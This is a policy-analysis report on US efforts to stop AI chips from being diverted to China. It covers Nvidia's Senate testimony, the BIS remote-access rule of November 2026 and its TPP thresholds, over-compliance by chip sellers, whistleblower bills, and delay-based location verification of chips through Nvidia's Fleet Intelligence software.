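KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes Huang telling the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He accepted that smugglers had taken servers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said it happened somewhere down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. He wanted companies and the government to share information.

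When Nvidia checks its supply chain, it cannot search a warehouse without the owner's consent, question a buyer under oath or look up the buyer's bank accounts. The US government can do some of these things, at least with a foreign government's help, and it still took more than two years to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though it is still investigating.

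Warren offered another explanation, accusing Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits for years by putting national security at risk. When Republican senator John Kennedy asked Huang whether his relationship with an executive whose company was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips had raised any red flags, Huang replied, "No red flags."

A simple calculation shows why the senators' suspicion is reasonable. Suppose a seller makes 60 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, which is close to Nvidia's operating margin in recent years. The maximum civil fine for an unlawful sale is normally two dollars for each dollar sold. A seller that cared only about money would therefore lose by making the sale only if the chance of receiving the maximum fine were more than

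0.60 / 2 = 30%.

Fines are often well below the maximum. At the rate Seagate paid, about 27 cents per dollar of sales, a seller with a 60% margin would still make a profit even if it were certain to be caught. This calculation leaves out prison sentences, the loss of export privileges and reputational damage, all of which would matter to Nvidia. But BIS's ordinary fines seem to give a very profitable company little financial reason to investigate a doubtful customer.

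Nvidia's profit does not prove that it chose not to look, and the no-sell listing is evidence against that claim. The strongest evidence for the senators' view is how quickly Nvidia introduced stricter controls once the scandal broke. Some of these controls required no new laws or information from the government. If Nvidia could shorten its list of approved buyers within weeks, it could have done so a year earlier, although its competitors might then have won the customers it turned away.

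The government would also find it hard to punish Nvidia severely. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations, but prosecutors do not view the company as a target, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by KIOS. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and the board brought him back 11 days later. President Trump said that he had personally convinced the board to do so, partly because the stock market was falling. If the chief executive's brief absence worried the president enough to intervene, a threat to suspend Nvidia's export privileges would not be very believable.

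### Nvidia's new controls

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's board announced a committee to oversee national security policy and export compliance. Nvidia also created compliance posts, shortened its list of approved buyers in Asia, limited cloud companies' business with Chinese customers, and began requiring customers to run software that tracks its chips.

A board committee could deal with part of the problem Meeks described, since compliance staff could take their concerns to it if the chief executive had a conflict of interest. Much depends on details such as whether the committee hears from those staff without executives present, and whether the people in the new posts can stop a sale on their own authority. Directors owe their duties to Nvidia and its shareholders, which gives them good reason to avoid a criminal case but less reason to prevent diversion that nobody is likely to trace back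 to the company.

The shorter buyer list may make more practical difference. Customers must satisfy Nvidia before they can buy under an approved list, whereas a no-sell list lets them buy until someone finds a reason to stop them. With fewer approved buyers, the same staff can also visit each one more often and learn more about its owners. But a company dropped from the list may try to get chips from one that remains on it, so Nvidia still has to watch for approved buyers whose orders suddenly grow.

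A shorter list also gives Nvidia a great deal of power over the Asian cloud business. A company that Nvidia drops has no right of appeal like the one it would have against a government decision, and may never learn the reason. Nvidia could favour customers who buy more of its other products, or those in which it has invested. Governments might accept this in exchange for faster enforcement, but they would be letting a private supplier decide which companies can compete, without published criteria that anyone could use to challenge its choices.

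### Holding employees to account

Prosecutors have so far concentrated on individuals. The Justice Department said in November 2026 that it had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. It did not identify any of them as connected with Megaspeed. In one Florida case, the department charged four people over Nvidia chip exports to China that it says took place between September 2023 and November 2025.

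Super Micro is a large American supplier of servers built around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the company, including one of its founders, with conspiring to send billions of dollars' worth of servers to China without licences. They did not charge Super Micro itself. Prosecutors allege that the defendants also deceived the company's own compliance staff.

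If that is true, the people selling the servers knew what was happening, but the people checking the sales did not. A compliance department depends on its colleagues for much of its information about customers, and those colleagues may earn more if the sale goes ahead. The threat of up to 20 years in prison gives salespeople a strong personal reason not to lie, unlike a fine on their employer. But prosecutors have to prove that a defendant broke the law wilfully, so employees who were careless, or whose company never told them to ask questions, are much less likely to be convicted.

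Congress has considered rewarding employees who report chip smuggling. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced by Republican Mike Rounds and co-sponsored by Democrat Mark Warner. It still needed House approval and the president's signature. The bill would require BIS to set up a secure reporting platform within 120 days of the bill becoming law. Anyone whose original information led to a successful enforcement action could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Federal employees could not claim rewards for work done as part of their jobs.

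The reward on a fine as large as the $252 million Applied Materials paid would be between about $25 million and $76 million, enough to compensate most people for losing a career in the industry. The bill would also forbid employers from dismissing or harassing employees who lawfully report a violation. This could help with failures like the one alleged at Super Micro, since a warehouse worker or data centre technician may notice missing machines long before a compliance officer does.

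The rewards come from fines the government collects, so an informant who exposes a shell company with no assets might get nothing, while one who exposes a violation by a large manufacturer could become rich. The bill therefore gives employees the strongest reason to report on the big companies that governments rely on to check everyone else, where BIS probably most needs help.

The bill would require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report, and to update the whistleblower every 30 days while the investigation continued. Kessler told Congress in July that his officials already had more leads than they could handle. The bill would put money from export fines into a fund for the programme, but rewards for tips would not pay for the agents needed to check them, for example by counting servers in Singapore.

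## Overseas data centres and the November 2026 rule on remote access

In 2025 a Chinese company could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but it could rent them in Malaysia. The chips stayed in a data centre whose owner had imported them legally. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of that growth to data centres built to serve China. In November 2026 the US government closed most of this gap, mainly by making chip sellers and data centre operators responsible for knowing who rents the chips.

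### Why renting was allowed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that computing over a network was a service outside its rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasoning that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. In October 2023 BIS restricted shipments of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But the restriction did not mention rentals, so a company could reasonably read it as applying only to whoever received the hardware.

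One of the documents BIS published in May 2025 warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud company might require a licence if the chips would train AI models "for or on behalf of" companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country (Mondaq, *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement*, 2025). The warning rested on older rules about weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so a seller needed a licence only if it knew that the models would be used for those purposes, or that there was a high probability of it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the training itself as a red flag. If a cloud company's Chinese customer was training a shopping assistant, the seller had to ask some questions but could probably go ahead.

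BIS also warned that it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if the company had broken no rule. A listing could ruin a data centre operator, but the warning gave operators no clear way to tell in advance which customers were acceptable.

Sellers still needed a licence to ship advanced chips to companies from restricted countries, wherever those companies operated. Exporters had asked whether the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had ended this requirement, and BIS confirmed that it had not, in guidance that Holland & Knight (2026) summarised in June. A supplier therefore needed US permission to sell even one H100 to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, although the subsidiary could apparently rent thousands without anyone's permission.

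### A limit of about 758 H100s

BIS's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to the EAR. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted-country companies, or that will do so. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips involved. (The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order, but it covers the same kinds of chip as before.)

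National Law Review gives the H100's exact score as 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

That many chips would fit in 95 ordinary servers and draw about half a megawatt. Under the May 2025 guidance, sellers were supposed to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts, so the new limit can apply to a customer using a small part of such a data centre. With Nvidia's newer chips, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would be enough to exceed the limit. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit, although that allowance applied to shipments and not to rentals.

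A customer can still do serious work below the limit. If 758 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they would perform

758 × 7.8 million × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

At that rate they would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which Biden's order required reports. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, released in December 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections. A company renting just under the limit could get that many chip-hours in about five months. The rule therefore prevents a Chinese company from renting enough compute at one overseas site to train a frontier model, but not from training a model on the scale of V3 over several months.

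The limit applies to capacity, apparently regardless of how long the rental lasts. Read literally, the rule covers a customer who rents 800 H100s for an afternoon but not one who rents 700 for a year, although the second does far more computing. Capacity is easier to check than total computing because an operator knows how many chips it has assigned to a customer before the work starts, without estimating how efficiently the customer will use them.

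Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States because, as National Law Review points out, the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new requirement, while a data centre in Norway would need a licence to provide them. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers would have applied to the Virginia rental, but it was still a draft in autumn 2025. According to WilmerHale, the section does not exempt American companies' data centres abroad.

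### Counting customers and buildings

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre. Each has about 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they have more than 14 million. Whether the data centre needs a licence to receive more chips depends on whether it has to add the three companies' totals together.

The rule's wording is ambiguous about whether the limit applies to each company. In the rule's introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another. Katten reads the limit as applying to each company and advises operators to keep a running total for each corporate group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule does not clearly settle the question.

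If the limit applies to each company separately, a large buyer could split its order among front companies. If it applies to all customers from restricted countries combined, a big cloud company could exceed it through hundreds of small Chinese accounts, none of which could train a serious model. The per-company reading fits the stated purpose better, since BIS wanted to keep companies from training advanced models. But until BIS clarifies the limit, a cautious operator would have to assume the stricter, combined reading. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

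BIS was clearer about how to count capacity spread across several sites. An operator has to add up the capacity it provides across "linked" data centres, which are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data to work as a single system. The link can be digital, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by putting 500 H100s in each of two cities and letting the customer use them as one cluster.

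A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators. That would give it 2,800, nearly four times the limit, and no operator would have an obvious reason to apply for a licence. Training one model across all four at once would be difficult and might make them count as linked data centres, but the customer could run separate experiments at each or train a model in stages. Heim and colleagues doubted that a developer could find enough large providers to split a run among, but many companies can provide 700 H100s.

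### Compute "to or for" a company

A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. Volvo Cars is based in Gothenburg, but its majority owner, Geely, is headquartered in Hangzhou, China. On an ordinary reading of the test, a Norwegian data centre renting 1,000 H100s to Volvo Cars would need a licence before it could take delivery of more.

BIS also expects data centre operators to check whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer, partly to stop companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs and restructurings. Holland & Knight thinks this stretches the idea of an ultimate parent beyond ownership. An operator can look up a shareholder in a registry, but control may depend on a private agreement, a loan or a family connection.

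The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond the company that signs the contract. They cover a data centre whose customer is based outside the restricted countries but trains AI models for a company from one of them, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. Without the first two cases, a Chinese developer could avoid the rule by hiring a Singaporean firm to do the training.

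Providing models is a much broader category. A French developer that rents 5,000 H100s and sells thousands of businesses access to its chatbot may well have a few Chinese customers. The data centre would have to find out about those customers and work out how much of the developer's compute, if any, it was providing "for" them. It could reasonably treat the amount as tiny, but only the developer would have the figures.

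Operators may have no right to ask for this information under their existing contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects some operators to renegotiate, and their customers may then have to change the terms they offer their own customers.

### Recommendation systems

Chinese internet companies can rent unlimited compute overseas for commercial recommender systems without a licence under section 744.24. These systems rank or suggest products and content for users, for example by choosing the next video on a social media app. BIS excluded them from the licence requirement because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The supplier has to send BIS a report identifying the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks made.

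The excluded chips must serve recommender systems exclusively, so a customer cannot use them to train a chatbot overnight. The exclusion also does not cover any system that generates text, images, software or other new content. An operator may find these limits hard to enforce, because large recommender systems use many of the same chips as other AI models, and companies have begun to build recommender systems with techniques from language models. Billing records would show how many chips the customer used but not whether its software ranked videos or wrote captions for them. Workload classification might help, but the customer would have a good reason to disguise its work.

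The exclusion may also conflict with the rule's introduction. Katten notes that, under the introduction, operators serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days but will then need a licence. It advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

### When a lawful rental becomes a transfer

A data centre might receive its chips lawfully, rent them to Japanese customers for a year and then sign a large Chinese customer. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which requires a licence, even though the hardware has not moved or changed hands. The requirement applies to whichever company has the chips at the time, even if it had no part in importing them. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out compute, but it can now control many rentals by regulating the hardware they run on.

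Section 744.24 requires sellers that ship covered hardware without a licence to notify the recipient that any later change to a restricted use will need BIS authorisation, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A buyer that ignores the notice will find it hard to claim that it did not know the rules.

Operators that were already serving restricted-country companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. BIS will review applications case by case, so an operator that files promptly could still have to cut off a customer because BIS has not yet decided.

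It is less clear what the licence would authorise. If a data centre has rented the same 1,000 chips to the same Chinese customer since 2025, nobody has shipped anything new and the use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The stated consequence of continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions", which could mean that BIS stops the operator from buying more chips. For a growing data centre company this might be as bad as a fine, and BIS would not have to prove in court that an unchanged rental was an unlawful transfer.

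### The chain of checks

Most data centre operators outside the United States have little direct contact with BIS, but all of them need suppliers. The rule uses that relationship. Suppose a neocloud in Japan orders 100 servers from an American manufacturer:

1. The neocloud checks its customers, including who owns or controls them and whether they are training models for anyone else.
2. The manufacturer obtains enough information about those checks to show that the sale does not need a licence, and has to be able to give it to BIS.
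3. If the neocloud refuses to provide the information, or can't, the manufacturer has a red flag. BIS will presume that it has "knowledge" of a prohibited use unless it resolves the matter before shipping.

The 2024 proposal gave cloud companies good reason to know as little as possible about their customers. Now a neocloud that knows too little about its customers may be unable to buy servers, because the seller can decline the order without searching anyone's files or inspecting their code.

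A neocloud may have honest reasons to refuse, such as a promise of confidentiality to its customers. Before the rule, it could often keep that promise without losing much. Now it has to weigh confidentiality against its supply of chips, which gives the largest suppliers even more power over the companies that buy from them, as well as information about much of the cloud market.

The supplier still sees only what the neocloud shows it. A neocloud that has been fooled by a shell company will pass on false information in good faith, and a dishonest one can send false records. The supplier makes money by completing the sale, so it has an incentive to collect records that look adequate without checking further. BIS would have to examine some of those records and compare them with what the data centres are doing.

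Buyers also cannot avoid the chain by assembling servers abroad. Under the usual de minimis rules, a foreign-made product may fall outside the EAR if American parts make up only a small share of its value. BIS has said that sellers cannot rely on this exemption if they know their product will be put to a prohibited use.

The seller's greatest risk may come from data centre customers that will never use the new chips. The rule, as quoted by National Law Review, requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that "is providing or will provide" more than the permitted amount. Read literally, this wording means that one large Chinese customer could hold up an operator's entire expansion. If a site already rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, delivering even one new server there would require a licence, even if the server were for a Japanese hospital.

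### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Unlike section 744.24, this requirement has no minimum quantity, so a university in Bangkok may need a licence for one server. BIS will review each application separately and consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates.

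A supplier can ship without this licence if the final recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but must report every such transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to The National Law Review, the report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

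Officials therefore review a sale to a Malaysian neocloud beforehand, but read about a sale to a Microsoft data centre in the same country afterwards. The reports should give BIS a good running record of how many chips American companies have delivered to each country. They will be much less useful for monitoring remote access, because they do not have to include the cloud customers who later rent the chips. Section 744.24 still applies to American operators, but BIS would have to find out separately whether one had broken it.

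The difference in treatment also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, because they can promise a Malaysian customer new capacity without waiting for a licence, while a local competitor cannot. BIS presumably trusts them because it can more easily punish a company based in the United States, as it can with Microsoft in the UAE. But where a company is headquartered is only a rough guide to how well it checks its customers.

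### Stricter limits set by sellers

Earlier in November, before the government published the rule, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia reportedly did not put the demand in writing. After the rule came out, sellers reportedly told neoclouds to drop their Chinese customers altogether.

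BIS has also announced a 50% test of its own. In the new rule's introduction, BIS says the 2023 restriction on chips shipped "for an entity" in China had always covered more than deliveries to that entity. Under this reading, as Holland & Knight describes it, a seller needed a licence if a restricted-country company was the buyer behind the sale or remotely used more than half of the data centre's compute.

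The table shows how much each limit would allow a data centre with 10,000 H100s to rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

| Limit | What it measures | Maximum at a site with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's reading of the 2023 restriction | One company's share of the site's compute | 5,000 |
| Nvidia's demand | All Chinese customers' share of the operator's business | About 4,900, if business means compute |
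| Section 744.24 | Capacity provided to restricted-country companies | 757, either for each company or for all of them together |
| Sellers' reported demand after the rule | Any Chinese customer | None |

Nvidia's demand would have allowed more than six times as much Chinese use at this site as section 744.24 does. At a small site, the percentage tests are stricter than the new limit. If a neocloud has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to one Chinese company, it provides only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new limit, but it fails both percentage tests. For a single Chinese customer, the two BIS limits allow the same amount of use at a site with about 1,516 H100s. An operator has to meet both limits.

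National Law Review regards BIS's reading of the 2023 restriction as retroactive, and companies that relied on the earlier advice about cloud services have reason to complain. BIS can answer that the two positions are compatible, because the restriction covered the shipment that made the rental possible, whereas the advice was about the rental itself. The phrase "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and a data centre built solely to serve one Chinese company is in a fairly ordinary sense "for" that company. But if BIS already believed this in May 2025, it is odd that its warning to cloud suppliers that month relied on the rules about weapons and military intelligence.

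BIS wants companies to voluntarily disclose violations of the older restriction as BIS now interprets it. Disclosure may reduce a company's penalty, but the company would be admitting a violation it might have been able to dispute. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before disclosing.

### Whether sellers are going too far

Over-compliance means refusing business that the law allows. Whether the demand to drop Chinese customers qualifies depends partly on the customer. A neocloud that drops a Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s may just be obeying section 744.24, if it cannot get a licence, but one that drops a Chinese game studio renting 20 is giving up a customer that BIS has not told it to refuse. As a general policy, refusing all Chinese customers goes further than the rule, because it leaves a neocloud with no use for the recommender exclusion and no reason to apply for a licence.

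Refusing to sell to neoclouds that have Chinese customers may still be sensible for the seller. The neocloud earns the rent from the game studio, while the seller earns none of it and has to check that the studio and its parent are within the limits. If the seller gets this wrong, BIS could fine it up to twice the value of the shipment. The seller also loses very little by refusing, as long as other buyers want the same chips.

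The rule's uncertainties make a ban more attractive. BIS might count all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, in which case the game studio could push the total over the limit. Katten recommends that operators prohibit restricted-country use in their contracts and reserve the right to audit customers and to suspend or terminate their service. It also recommends tracking each customer group's compute against the limit, which would be largely unnecessary if nobody from a restricted country could sign up. A company that followed both recommendations could later relax the ban for small customers if it decided their business was worth the extra work.

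BIS could reduce over-compliance quite easily. It could specify that the limit applies to each corporate group, and set a much lower threshold below which an operator needs only a basic identity check. It could also promise not to penalise a seller that obtained certain documents and had no reason to doubt them. These changes would still allow some evasion, but at present Nvidia and a few server makers decide how much Chinese business the world's data centres can have, even though the government has already set a limit.

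### Who can appeal

If BIS refuses a licence, the applicant can appeal to the head of BIS. The applicant can expect less help from the courts, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review. Even so, the applicant knows what the government decided and which rule applied.

The Chinese game studio has no such right if its neocloud ends the contract. The studio can sue for breach, but the contract may well allow termination for export control reasons. It also cannot make the neocloud apply for a licence. A neocloud that loses its supply because it kept the studio as a customer is in a similar position.

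An unwritten demand is particularly hard to challenge. The operator cannot tell whether "51% of business" means revenue, chips or hours of use, and it has no text to cite to prove that it complied. Nvidia can also change the number without notice. If Nvidia published the demand with definitions and a way to ask for reconsideration, operators would at least know what they had to do, though competition authorities might scrutinise the demand more closely.

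### Who wrote the rule, and BIS's power to issue it

BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The same disagreement was visible when the Treasury Secretary publicly blamed Commerce for the delay in listing Megaspeed.

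The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, who had resigned only days earlier, may have helped the rule's supporters. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rule to the scandal, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. But the idea was much older, and Congress had been considering a bill on it since the previous year.

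Companies must now go to BIS, which did not write the rule, for guidance and licences. BIS officials will decide how to count customers and whether a recommender system qualifies, and will bring the enforcement cases. If they think the limit is too low, they could weaken it by granting licences generously. If Treasury disagrees, a neocloud could receive a licence and then lose it when the political balance shifts.

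BIS itself may have doubted that it had the power to do this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill from Republican congressman Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to the use of chips over a network. Lawler told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

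WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. BIS's authority is clearer when it requires a licence for a new shipment, which is ordinary export control, than when it treats a new rental contract as a transfer of chips that have not moved. The bill would remove much of the doubt. Depending on its final wording, it could also let BIS control rentals from data centres inside the United States, which BIS cannot do under section 744.24.

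Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with large arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. The bill mainly responds to the government's willingness to sell chips to China, and would do little about Chinese companies renting them in a third country.

### Objections and the response in Malaysia

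Lawyers who advise data centre operators have concentrated on the practical difficulties. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the rule to be onerous because operators have to measure capacity across all their customers, ask customers about their own customers and obtain licences within 90 days, while important terms remain unclear. These complaints are reasonable, especially the one about the deadline. Large operators will cope better than small ones, which may have no compliance staff and depend on one or two Chinese tenants for most of their income.

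China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and interfering in China's technology trade with other countries. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, claimed that the rule violated understandings between the two governments and warned that China would take "necessary measures". If it does, a data centre in Southeast Asia could face pressure from both sides, because its chips come from American suppliers and much of its revenue comes from Chinese customers. In Congress, John Moolenaar welcomed the rule.

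The US Commerce Department has also warned that it will consider restricting imports from countries that tolerate evasion, adding licence requirements for them or lowering their status in the export control system. This gives a host government a reason to monitor data centres on its territory, even if it does not object to their Chinese customers.

Malaysia was already tightening its rules. In July 2025 it started requiring companies to notify the government at least 30 days before exporting or transhipping American AI chips. In November 2026, shortly before the American rule, its trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

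Comparing a data centre's chip imports with its power use can reveal missing or unused chips. If a data centre has imported 10,000 H100s, the chips alone should draw about 7 megawatts at full load. If the site never uses more than 2 megawatts, most of the chips are idle, still in boxes or somewhere else, and Malaysian officials could then inspect the site. But a site that rented every one of its chips to a Chinese company would pass this test, because its imports and power use would match.

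## Chips that report their location

Import records and power bills can suggest that chips are missing from a data centre, and an inspector can go and look, but smugglers may be able to fool the inspector. In a case brought in March 2026, US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to pass inspections, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A replica may look right in a rack, but it cannot produce the digital signature of the chip it imitates. Some members of Congress want location checks that could use this difference, and in November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require a looser kind of tracking for many of its customers.

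### What a signed reply can prove

The best-known method is delay-based location verification. A modern AI chip contains a secret key for signing messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check which chip signed a message. Erich Grunewald, the researcher who described the smugglers' shell companies, explained the method to Transformer in 2025. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long this took. Each message should be new and unpredictable, because otherwise an accomplice near the server could replay the chip's old replies.

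Suppose the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second and have to go out and back, so the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km

from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km away. A server in Bangkok would settle less, because a circle of 1,000 km around Bangkok takes in a corner of Yunnan. There, the reply would have to arrive within about 8 milliseconds to rule China out.

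The chip is probably much closer than the limit, since cables rarely run straight and the network equipment and the signing both take time. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit, so a slow connection makes it harder for an honest owner to show that the chip is where it should be. A dishonest owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't easily make it look closer. The one exception is radio, which travels through air at about 300,000 km per second and would raise the limit to 1,500 km, but a smuggler would need a chain of radio towers to use it.

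The method gives only an approximate position. GPS would be exact, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or still in its box. The method also depends on the key staying secret. Somebody who extracted it could use a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

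Location verification is a tool against chip diversion, but it does almost nothing to address remote access, because even a perfectly accurate reply from a chip doesn't identify who is using it.

Location reporting looks cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, estimated that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. The system would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server estimate may be too high, since a demonstration on H100s used servers that Google already rents out. Critics said that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, answered that Nvidia's documentation shows the key is already in the chips, and IAPS estimated in one case that the work could take as little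 as six months.

### What Nvidia's software records

Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as a service to help data centre operators find overheating machines and failing parts. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and made it generally available for free in May 2026. A small program on each server, called an agent, sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. Nvidia publishes the agent's code and says the agent can read a machine's settings but not change them.

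Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collected as of August 2026, before Nvidia made the agent compulsory for anyone. The table gives the items that matter most for oversight.

| Item | Nvidia's reason for collecting it | What it could tell a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of each chip | Warranty and inventory | Whether a chip that Nvidia sold is running in this customer's fleet |
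| Public IP address | Tracing and auditing outside access | Roughly where the machine is, unless its traffic passes through another address |
| How busy the chip and its memory are | Performance and capacity planning | How heavily the customer uses the chip |
| Traffic between chips | Finding bottlenecks | Whether many chips are working on one job |
| Power use | Energy accounting | Whether the chip is idle |

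The list contains no coordinates and no response times. An IP address is weak evidence of location because an owner can route traffic through another country. Customers can also group their machines into "compute zones", one for each site, but according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* the machines start out unassigned and the customer chooses their zones.

Exame cites a December 2025 Reuters report that it was possible to estimate which country a chip was in from how long machines took to communicate with Nvidia's servers, a simple form of delay-based verification. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* said at the time that Nvidia had only demonstrated this privately and had not formally confirmed that the software could find a chip's physical location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud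 esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has still not explained how it will verify location during an audit.

Fleet Intelligence uses signatures to show that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. Every day, or on request, the chip signs measurements of its own firmware, and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects. The signatures do not authenticate the IP address, which comes from an agent running on a machine the customer controls. Nvidia supports these checks only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Since the delay-based demonstration used H100s, the lack of Hopper support may have more to do with Nvidia's product than with the hardware.

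### Who sees the data

The data goes to Nvidia's cloud service and then to the customer. The customer can download an Nvidia-signed list of its chips, which Nvidia recommends on its *Reports* page for audits and regulatory compliance. Anyone can check the signature with a free program. A valid signature proves that Nvidia's service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the file may be incomplete because the customer chooses the period and can limit the report to certain groups of machines. To find missing chips, an auditor would have to compare the serial numbers with a separate record of the customer's purchases.

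In its announcement of the requirement, Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". Neither the announcement nor Nvidia's documentation describes a direct feed to the government, so BIS would see the data on request, normally through the customer. BIS could also ask Nvidia, as its investigators did in 2025 when they wanted the records of sales to Megaspeed.

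It is less clear how much Nvidia learns about location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in early November 2026 that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. Yet according to the documentation, the agent sends public IP addresses to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia may be treating an IP address as separate from the location inferred from it, or some customers may withhold the address, since Nvidia describes the data as "customer managed and customizable".

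The distinction could matter legally. If Nvidia's servers held good evidence that a customer's chips were in China, Nvidia would find it hard to deny "knowledge" the next time it sold to that customer. Because holding the location data could oblige it to act, Nvidia has a reason to leave the data with its customers and let BIS ask them for it, even though Nvidia is in a much better position to notice when a chip turns up in the wrong country.

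### From an option to a condition of supply

When Fleet Intelligence first appeared, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. Nvidia then took that choice away in two steps. At the start of November 2026, it reportedly began requiring enrolment from Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners, a status that brings Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, it announced that it would require the software for all neoclouds outside the United States.

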